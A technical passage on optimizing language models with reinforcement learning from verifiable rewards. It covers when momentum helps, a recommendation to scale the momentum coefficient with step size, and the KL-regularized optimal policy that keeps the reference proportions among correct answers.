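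Momentum gave no consistent benefit in these experiments. The cosine similarity between each new gradient and the accumulated momentum was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning but about zero in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the near-zero similarity to the changing data. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, reply that the usual momentum setting is too low for the small step sizes in this kind of training, so sampling noise hides the gain. They recommend raising the momentum coefficient $\beta$ as the step size $\eta$ falls, to keep $\eta/(1-\beta)$ constant. On a 32-billion-parameter model, a higher coefficient in AdamW raised average validation accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

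The theory behind this advice concerns speed and stability, because its objective includes an explicit KL penalty of strength $\kappa$ and has a single optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa}.$$

This policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so correct answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. In the earlier example, the two correct answers keep their three-to-one ratio, and a very weak penalty gives the same probabilities as rejection sampling, 0.75 and 0.25. The explicit penalty selects the closest correct policy, which ordinary policy gradient only approximates.
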